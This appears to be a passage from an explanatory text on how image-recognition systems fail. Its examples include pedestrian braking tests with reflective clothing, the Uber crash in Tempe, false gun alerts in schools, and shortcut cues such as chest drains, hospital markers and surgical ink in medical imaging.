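IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the mannequin. A figure below 100% means that the car hit the mannequin in at least one run. With low beams, the results were:

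| | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
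| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams, the Honda reduced its speed by 40%, the Mazda by 68% and the Subaru by 100%. Over all 167 runs, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru hit it once, when the mannequin wore reflective strips.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the reflective strips. The clearest comparison is the Mazda at 20 lux, where the average speed reduction was 84% for plain black clothing and zero when strips were added. The Honda's result without street lighting is less informative because the car did not slow for plain black clothing either.

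Kidd and Spivey ended a set of runs early if a car failed to respond twice in a row. The Honda made 55 runs across 26 combinations of outfit, lighting and direction, or about two per combination. Its zeros for the strips therefore come from about a dozen runs, and the Mazda's from about as many. That is enough to rule out an occasional lapse, but too few to explain smaller differences, such as why the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests, and they found no evidence that more street lighting made braking worse.

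Strips on the joints have the opposite effect on human drivers, because they show the movement of the arms and legs, which people readily recognise as walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered separate bright pieces rather than a complete human form, but IIHS states that the cause is not clear.

It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to image recognition. Kidd and Spivey report that all three cars used one or more forward-facing cameras and that two also had radar, but they do not say which two. At least one of the cars that did not respond to the strips must therefore have had radar. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which the colour of a sweatshirt should hardly affect, so the clothing probably affected the results through the camera. But the tests do not show whether the network gave the mannequin a low score, the tracker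 failed to connect the strips, or the software did not brake because the camera and radar gave conflicting results.

A good score in the standard test did not guarantee good performance with other clothes. The Honda had earned "advanced", one grade below the top, in an earlier IIHS night-time rating that used mannequins in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard mannequin may encourage manufacturers to design their systems for its appearance, and recommend testing with more varied clothing.

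IIHS did not test the clothing that road workers usually wear, which has reflective strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring organisation AAA, used a mannequin in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the kind that road crews and emergency workers wear. It tested a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3, also at 40 km/h.

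In daylight, the workwear did not worsen detection and sometimes improved it. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. The bright reflection of the car's headlights probably contributes to this loss, because unfamiliar clothing alone would also have caused trouble by day.

AAA also found that night-time braking had improved. With the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the cars avoided 60% of collisions, compared with none in its 2019 tests. Clothing can therefore still cause failures in systems that have become much better at detecting the standard mannequin.

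### The woman with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists these labels and predictions:

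| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
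| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions were wrong. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, and so lost the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

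Even a steady label might not have solved the problem, because when the software kept "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to estimate her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. A person pushing a bicycle has part of a bicycle's shape but can walk in any direction. The bicycle probably contributed to the changing labels, but the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

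The crash is only indirect evidence about image recognition. The car's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but NTSB attributes the first label in the table to the radar and all the later ones to the lidar. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact.

The car could have stopped in time. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before that point.

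The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision within its limits. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

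The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was active. Volvo later simulated the collision with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

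Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show which change helped. Uber also already knew what had gone wrong in this scene, so the result does not show how the system would handle other people with large objects.

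### People who use wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Mobility aids cause a similar labelling problem. A wheelchair adds wheels and a frame, and the person in it is lower than someone standing. If someone else is pushing the wheelchair, the two people's outlines overlap. A detector that deletes overlapping boxes with the same label might remove one person as a duplicate.

*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents a dataset for such cases, made by filming volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Its nine labels distinguish people walking with a walker from people resting on one, and people pushing empty wheelchairs from people pushing occupied ones. When someone pushes an occupied wheelchair, the pusher, the seated person and the whole group each have their own label. This lets a detector report both people even though their boxes overlap. Separating the person from the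 equipment, which Uber's labels in Tempe did not do, could also help a self-driving car.

In a comparison of seven detectors and three trackers, YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN were the best detectors, while the trackers differed little. These three have quite different designs, so the task does not seem to require any single type of network.

This comparison does not measure how often a car would fail to brake for someone in a wheelchair. A braking system has its own sensors, labels and thresholds, and may have been trained on few or no images of wheelchairs. Volunteers in one outdoor setting also represent only part of the variety on real roads, where people may have fallen or be in other rare postures.

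### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert software to search its camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, the software sent an alert about a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps.

The software looks for people in each frame and examines the objects around them. Omnilert's staff check a possible gun before the school district receives the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that in this case they saw "what appeared to be a firearm". The district's safety staff then make their own assessment and either cancel the alert or call the police.

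According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert arrived at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

Police surrounded the student and three friends, who were waiting for a ride after football practice. According to the friends' lawsuit, officers drew their guns, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

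Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the perceived threat came from "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and not from the bag by itself, according to The Baltimore Banner. The student was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. But a spokesperson for Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the picture.

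Both explanations could be right, because the network processes the hand and the object together. Pictures of people with guns usually show a hand gripping something, so the grip can become a shortcut for "gun". Researchers could test this by covering first the bag and then the hand in the original frame, and comparing the scores. Without such a test, the inspector's explanation plausibly describes what the picture contained but does not prove which pixels caused the alert.

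The inspector's office also found that the district had received thousands of alerts since it bought the system in 2023, and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Staff therefore had to dismiss almost every alert, though the dismissed alerts were not necessarily errors. A police officer's holstered pistol, for example, could produce a correct detection that needs no response.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on her phone. Investigators concluded that someone viewing an alert this way could easily overlook the message cancelling it. She noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police. Fifteen people had received the alert. The inspector's office could not confirm that the district had trained its principals, because the district supplied no attendance records.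 The office recommended regular training and a review of how many people receive alerts.

The student and his friends are Black, and his grandfather suspected racial bias. The inspector's office found none, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete because a network can make more mistakes for one group even when race is not an input. For example, a dark object may stand out less against dark skin, which could affect how the network processes its outline. Investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups to test for such a difference. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the students had been white, which testing the software could not answer.

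Government Technology reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but maintained that the system had responded as designed. The district's superintendent defended it in similar terms. If the software is only meant to select pictures for people to check, one false alert is normal. The students, however, were affected by the whole process, including the message that the principal missed.

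They sued Omnilert, the county, its police department and the school district on 17 November 2026. Their claims include false arrest, unreasonable search and negligence, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. They want damages and a ban on the district's use of Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Len Kamdang, who represents the students, says in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that the case is about people letting AI replace their judgment. An Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News that the picture closely resembled a gun and that the company's involvement ended once its system showed the event as resolved.

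### The clarinet in Florida

Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before the company notifies a school or the police, but the false alert got past them and the school went into lockdown.

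A clarinet is long, dark and narrow, like a rifle barrel, so its appearance alone may have caused the error, though the way the student held it may also have contributed. The principal told parents that there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. Whether or not this student was pretending, a system that treats posture as evidence of a gun will sometimes raise an alarm when children play.

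Jacobs reports no reply from ZeroEyes about the clarinet. In a general statement to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the company wrote that its analysts do not watch live video, that its platform does not use facial recognition, and that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That count is hard to interpret without the number of false alerts and missed guns. The Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave no figures on confirmed threats.

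### Why most gun alerts can be false

Even a detector that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alerts if guns are rare enough. Suppose it examines one million sightings of people, one of which shows a visible gun. If it raises a false alert in 1 of every 100,000 sightings without a gun, it will produce about ten false alerts and at most one true alert, so at best about one alert in eleven is correct.

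In general, let *g* be the share of sightings with a gun, *s* the share of those guns that the detector finds, and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of alerts that are correct is

*sg* / (*sg* + *f*(1 − *g*)).

If guns appear in one sighting in a million (*g*), the detector raises a false alarm in 1 in 100,000 sightings without a gun (*f*), and it detects every gun (*s* = 1), 9% of its alerts are correct. If the same detector searched for something that appeared in one sighting in a hundred, a million sightings would produce 10,000 correct alerts and about ten false alarms, so 99.9% of its alerts would be correct. A school therefore needs to know how often guns appear, as well as the false alarm rate, to estimate how many alerts will be correct.

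The number of cameras determines how often staff handle false alerts. The Maryland inspector counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's system. If each one recorded about a hundred sightings a day, an invented figure, the system would examine nearly a million sightings and produce nine or ten false alerts each day.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more guns. Suppose a higher threshold cut false alarms from ten to one per million sightings, while the share of visible guns found fell from 90% to 60%. The share of alerts that were correct would rise from about 8% to 38%, so most alerts would still be false.

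No detection threshold lets the software find a gun that does not appear on camera. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student while Omnilert's software was running. The company told Undark that he had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software. Clothing and bags also hide guns from cameras, so a value of *s* measured only on visible guns overstates the share of guns in a school that the system can find.

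## Skin markings and medical devices as misleading cues

A student's grip may have acted as a shortcut for "gun" in Maryland, but this is still a guess. In medicine, researchers have measured this kind of effect for chest drains, X-ray markers, surgical ink and rulers. All of these appear in images because of something staff did or suspected, so they can predict a diagnosis without being a sign of the disease.

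### How a network learns a shortcut

A shortcut begins with how a hospital produces its images, before a model is trained. Doctors put drains into patients who have a certain disease, so most images that show a drain are labelled with that disease.

Any feature that predicts the label helps to lower the training error, whether or not it is part of the disease. A drain is also easy to learn because it is a long tube with clear edges, whereas the disease may show only as a faint line. Once the network gets most answers right by detecting the drain, little error remains for it to reduce by learning the faint line.

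Testing the network on more images from the same hospital doesn't reveal the problem, because drains accompany the disease in those images too. The errors appear when the link between drains and disease changes, for example when a hospital uses the network on patients who have not yet had treatment.

### What a chest drain does to the odds

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out.

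Suppose that half of the training images show a pneumothorax, and that drains appear in 75% of these and in 25% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes' theorem,

odds given lung and drain = odds given lung alone × (0.75 / 0.25),

so a drain triples the odds. Without a drain the factor is 0.25 / 0.75, and the odds fall to a third.

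If the lung alone gives a probability of 1 in 3 (odds of 1 to 2), a drain raises the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. If the lung alone gives a probability of 2 in 3 (odds of 2 to 1), the lack of a drain lowers the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

| Lung alone | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 60% | 14% |
| 67% | 86% | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% |

With a 50% threshold, the system reports a pneumothorax in a treated patient with weak signs in the lung and misses one in an untreated patient with stronger signs.

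Multiplying the odds in this way assumes, not quite correctly, that the drain and the look of the lung are independent both among patients with a pneumothorax and among patients without one. A drain lets the lung expand again, which makes the signs fainter, but doctors may leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain. The real factor will therefore vary with the look of the lung.

For the training images, 40% is correct, because four in ten patients whose lungs look like this and who have no drain have a pneumothorax. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the lack of one carries no information. If half of the patients there have a pneumothorax, as in training, the correct probability for this patient is 67%, but the system still divides the odds by three because there is no drain, and gives 40%. It reports a pneumothorax in a new patient only if the signs in the lung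 alone would put the probability above 75%.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually harmless. A model that recognises pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it therefore works best for the patients who need it least, since whoever inserted the drain already knew the diagnosis.

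All of this might leave the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on how the system ranks patients. If the system divides the odds of every patient in the emergency department by three, their order stays the same, as it did when the blurred lens halved all the scores.

### Drains in real chest X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the effect by reviewing the mistakes of a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains.

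The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with chest drains and 0.77 without. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there was none. The overall AUROC largely obscured the poorer performance without drains because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test images had drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a simple algorithm to group the pneumothorax images by the features the network had computed. In the group with few errors, 84% of the images showed a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. The algorithm had no information about drains, so a developer could use it to look for shortcuts that nobody suspects. It worked less well on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where it failed to separate the kinds of abnormality that the network classified well from those it classified poorly.

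The drain itself may not have caused the whole difference in these comparisons. The pneumothoraces with and without drains were in different patients, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate when there was a drain. Wrong labels alone would lower the AUROC of the group without drains.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the drain. In CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, drains were not equally common in men and women, and networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. After the researchers balanced the images by drain, this difference was no longer statistically significant. Drains therefore probably caused much of the gap. A smaller gap with another cause could remain, because the test may have been too weak to detect it.

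A device can also be proper evidence. In the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the network had to separate normal images from abnormal ones. Its AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.91 overall. Hardware counted as abnormal in that task, so using it was appropriate. The same hardware could become a shortcut if the task were to find new fractures.

### What newer chest X-ray models show

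Many newer models learn from radiologists' reports as well as images. A common method, CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), gives an image and its matching text similar embeddings. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sourget and colleagues in which six models of this type all did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without.

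Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely. They did not retrain its image network, a ResNet-50, but attached 17 small classifiers to the outputs of successive layers. Each classifier computes little more than a weighted sum, so its success shows what information is easily available at that layer. They trained the classifiers to detect pneumothorax on 69,625 NIH images and tested them on 25,596 others.

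The last classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 gap in the 2019 study, but the two studies are hard to compare. In the MedCLIP test, both the group with drains and the group without them contained images with and without pneumothorax. If a drain raised every score in its group by the same factor, neither group's AUROC would change. The classifier could therefore rely heavily on drains even though the gap is small.

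The drain labels are also a problem. People labelled the drains in images with a pneumothorax, but a network labelled the rest. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three were labelled "no drain" although a small drain was visible. According to the labels, 63% of the test images with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 46% of those without one. By these figures, a drain would raise the odds of a pneumothorax by a factor of only 1.4. If many labels are wrong, images with and without drains are partly mixed, which usually makes a gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

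The layers at which confidence rises are weaker evidence that MedCLIP uses chest drains. In earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues, artificial shortcuts confined to one spot, such as a red square, made networks more confident in their later layers. MedCLIP's confidence on images with a pneumothorax also rose late, from the thirteenth of 16 blocks of layers, and Pedersen and colleagues take this as a sign that it uses drains. But its confidence also rose late on images without drains, so signs of the disease itself may only become available in the late layers.

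*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that answer questions in text, good average accuracy can hide failure on a particular diagnosis. The paper deals with whole diagnoses rather than drains, but it raises a labelling problem that affects both. Software extracted the labels in the public collections from written reports, and some images taken after treatment still have a positive label. If the air has gone but the drain remains, the drain is the only evidence for "pneumothorax" in that image, and training rewards the network for using it. The researchers therefore repeated their main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

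### Markers that identify the hospital

Some cues indicate where a patient was examined. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

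The difference was partly real, because most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. But the software that labelled these images also counted reports in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A DenseNet-121 correctly identified the source hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The scanner and later processing can leave traces all over an image. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, which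 used X-rays of COVID-19 patients, a change in how the X-ray device converts radiation into brightness reduced performance more than a change of institution.

The hospital an image came from is a strong clue to whether it is labelled as pneumonia. In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH collection, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without it. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image had an AUROC of 0.861 without using any information from the lungs.

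The network trained on both collections reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Much of the combined score must therefore come from telling the hospitals apart. On images from Indiana, where telling them apart did not help, the network scored 0.815.

Zech and colleagues then controlled the link directly. They drew five training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, always with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall but divided differently between the hospitals. The AUROCs were:

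| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | New images from both hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A stronger link made the network look better at the hospitals that supplied its training images, but not in Indiana. It may have made the network worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because the Indiana collection had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

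Using images from only one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network distinguished those taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues discovered why only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

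The experiment is from 2018 and used networks that are now old, but it tests the training data more than the network design. Any network that can identify which hospital an image came from can use the same difference in disease rates between hospitals.

Testing a system at a new hospital reveals whether it relies on a token that only one hospital uses, but not whether it relies on chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues warn that a network relying on common medical practice may perform well at many hospitals and still be of little use to doctors. To detect this, an external test would have to include patients at the stage when the system is supposed to help, such as new arrivals in an emergency department.

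### Ink and rulers beside moles

Dermatologists often photograph moles through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. They may also mark a mole for removal by drawing on the skin with gentian violet, a purple dye, so the mark indicates that a doctor found the mole suspicious.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe on three sets of images, each showing 130 moles and melanomas. Surgical ink markings raised the network's melanoma scores and increased its false-alarm rate on harmless moles by about 40 percentage points. Winkler and colleagues advise doctors to avoid such markings in images meant for a network.

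Scale bars had a similar effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Nothing else in the pictures changed, so only the bars could have changed the scores. This makes the evidence stronger than the comparison of patients with and without drains.

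Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, was tested on images of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without scale bars. Without a bar, it detected 20 of the melanomas and correctly classified 94 of the moles as harmless. Adding a bar made little difference to its detection of melanomas, but with four of the six bars, it classified between 0 and 47 of the moles as harmless. With the worst bar, it wrongly flagged every mole, and a doctor who relied on the result would have sent all 107 patients for further examination or surgery.

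Only two of the bars significantly reduced the AUROC, to 0.848 and 0.520. At least two others therefore caused dozens of false alarms while the order of the scores stayed roughly the same. The emergency department example shows the same pattern in the opposite direction; here, every score shifted upwards past a fixed threshold.

The likely explanation is that doctors measure and mark the moles that worry them, so rulers and ink were more common among the melanomas in the training images. Neither experiment tests this. A dark bar might also resemble the dark pigment of a melanoma. A general rule that rulers mean melanoma should have affected all six bars, so the look of each bar must matter too. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) add in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* that the effect of ink depends on a network's training images, so another product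 may respond differently.

Whether ink markings mislead a network also depends on what it is trained to distinguish. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell melanomas that had grown deeper into the skin from those that had not. They cropped out rulers where possible but left ink in the pictures. Every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, so ink could not distinguish suspicious lesions from harmless ones. It could still mislead the network if doctors outlined thicker melanomas more often, which Polesie and colleagues consider possible but unlikely.

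The figures for Moleanalyzer-pro date from January 2021 and may not apply to the current version. On its *Moleanalyzer pro* page, FotoFinder now advertises a heatmap that colours the areas that contributed most to the score, so users can see whether artefacts may have influenced it. A heatmap can help an attentive doctor notice such influence, but it does not correct the score. Zech and colleagues also considered heatmaps an inexact way to identify the features a network relies on.

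### Cutting out everything except the mole

Ink and rulers usually lie beside the mole, so removing the surrounding skin from the image seems an obvious remedy. Maron and colleagues tried this with segmentation, in which one network marks the pixels that belong to the lesion, software removes the rest, and a second network classifies what remains.

They trained ResNet50 classifiers on two public collections, HAM and ISIC, with whole pictures and with cut-out lesions. HAM contains considerably fewer rulers, ink marks and similar artefacts. They repeated each training run five times and tested the results on 688 pictures from four sources. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of moles cleared, in per cent:

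| Test images | HAM, whole | HAM, cut out | ISIC, whole | ISIC, cut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 89.4 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| The other public collection | 58.9 | 61.0 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
| Pedro Hispano hospital, Portugal | 63.2 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| German university hospitals | 75.7 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 68.7 |
| All | 66.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 |

Isolating the lesion from its surroundings helped in only three of the eight comparisons between single sources, and one of those three accounts for most of the overall gain. It reduced accuracy on images from the training collection, which would be expected if the surroundings contained either a shortcut that worked there or useful medical evidence.

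Cropping helped most on pictures from Portugal, most of which had black corners. Classifiers trained on whole HAM pictures found 95.5% of the melanomas in this set but correctly identified only 30.9% of the moles as benign. When Maron and colleagues cropped the pictures just enough to remove the corners, the share of moles correctly identified rose to 65.8%, while the share of melanomas found fell only to 93.5%. The corners had probably acted as a cue for melanoma.

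With the same cropping, the share of melanomas that the ISIC classifiers found fell from 82.0% to 67.5%. The share of moles they correctly classified as benign rose slightly, from 85.4% to 89.4%. If these classifiers also associated black corners with melanoma, some of their correct answers had depended on the corners. Removing a shortcut can therefore lower measured accuracy even when it makes the network rely on more relevant features. Maron and colleagues concede that cropping also changes the resolution and may cut off part of a lesion, so the corners are not the only possible explanation.

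The shape of the cut-out can itself mislead a classifier. When Maron and colleagues replaced the software's outlines of the Portuguese lesions with outlines drawn by a dermatologist, the balanced accuracy of the ISIC classifiers fell from 86.4% to 76.1%. They suspect that the classifiers had adapted to details of the software's outlines, such as smooth edges or a certain margin of skin. Segmentation also does not remove hairs and rulers that lie across the lesion.

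### Erasing devices from children's X-rays

A chest drain cannot be cropped out because it crosses the area the network has to examine, but it can be painted over. *PCXR-Copilot* (Li, Girten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this for children in intensive care at Boston Children's Hospital.

Annotators first traced the devices in 1,000 chest X-rays of 100 children. Half the images showed 19 or more devices, including tubes, wires and clips, and 354 showed a chest tube. Tracing took about 257 hours, and a senior annotator spent another 86 checking the tracings before a doctor reviewed them all again. A segmentation network trained on these tracings marks the device pixels, and an image generator fills the marked areas with likely content based on the surrounding tissue.

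The system then estimates the amount of fluid in the lungs from their average brightness, leaving out the ribs. Fluid makes lungs look whiter on an X-ray, but metal does too, so metal devices could make the estimate too high.

Painting over the devices reduced their contrast with the surrounding tissue by 67%. The rank correlation between the estimate and the share of the lung that devices covered also fell, from 0.126 to 0.049, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

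The correlation between devices and estimated lung fluid was already weak, though, and eliminating it may not be the right goal. Sicker children probably have both more devices and more fluid in their lungs, so even a perfect estimate might correlate with devices. Li and colleagues also had no X-rays of the same children taken at the same moment without devices, so they could not check the painted areas against the real anatomy.

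Some traces remained, especially of thin wires and where several devices overlapped. These traces have little effect on average brightness, but a classifier could learn to recognise a faint remnant of a drain, or the texture of a painted patch, as easily as the drain itself. Li and colleagues showed that suppression makes devices less visible and slightly less influential. They did not train a pneumothorax classifier on the altered images, so they did not test whether suppression would stop it from relying on drains.

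### What removal can destroy

The skin around a mole contains medical evidence. Maron and colleagues mention additional blood vessels and sun-damaged or aged skin, which are associated with a higher risk of skin cancer. Polesie and colleagues found that their tight crops made it hard to judge sun damage and other pigmented spots nearby. Seven dermatologists who saw the same crops as the network still had a higher AUROC (0.81 compared with 0.72), and they might have done better with more of the skin in view.

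On a chest X-ray, the pixels under a tube are a mixture of tube and lung. Painting over them replaces a poor measurement with a guess that is likely to look like the surrounding tissue. If the edge of a collapsed lung runs along the tube, this may erase the edge too. The image generator also works at 512 by 512 pixels, while the original X-rays are up to about 2,450 pixels wide. The lower resolution is enough for an average brightness but could blur a thin line.

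The devices are often the reason for the X-ray. Intensive care staff need to know whether a breathing tube or catheter is in the right place, and an image with the devices removed can't show that. A drain also indicates that the patient has been treated, which changes how a doctor interprets any remaining air. Li and colleagues therefore keep the device outlines and the original X-ray available next to the altered one, so a doctor can check doubtful areas against the original.

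## Artefacts from cameras, scanners and image processing

Even an X-ray without tubes or a photograph of an unmarked mole can contain imaging artefacts, and every stage from image capture to model input can add more.

### From the lens to the model

Dirt or grease on the lens scatters some light over the whole picture. A bright lamp can also reflect between the glass surfaces inside the lens and cause flare, which appears as pale spots or a haze. Widening the lens's adjustable opening, the aperture, lets in more light but narrows the range of distances in focus.

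The sensor turns the light into an electrical signal. Light arrives as separate photons, so the number that reaches a pixel varies by chance. If a pixel receives *N* photons on average, the typical variation is √*N*, which is 1% of the average when *N* is 10,000 and 10% when *N* is 100. This is why pictures taken in poor light look grainy. A higher ISO setting makes the picture brighter but adds no photons, so the noise gets brighter too.

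A slower shutter collects more light, but anything that moves while it is open leaves a smear. If a cyclist's image crosses the sensor at 400 pixels per second, the smear is 100 pixels long with an exposure of a quarter of a second and 0.4 pixels long with an exposure of a thousandth of a second.

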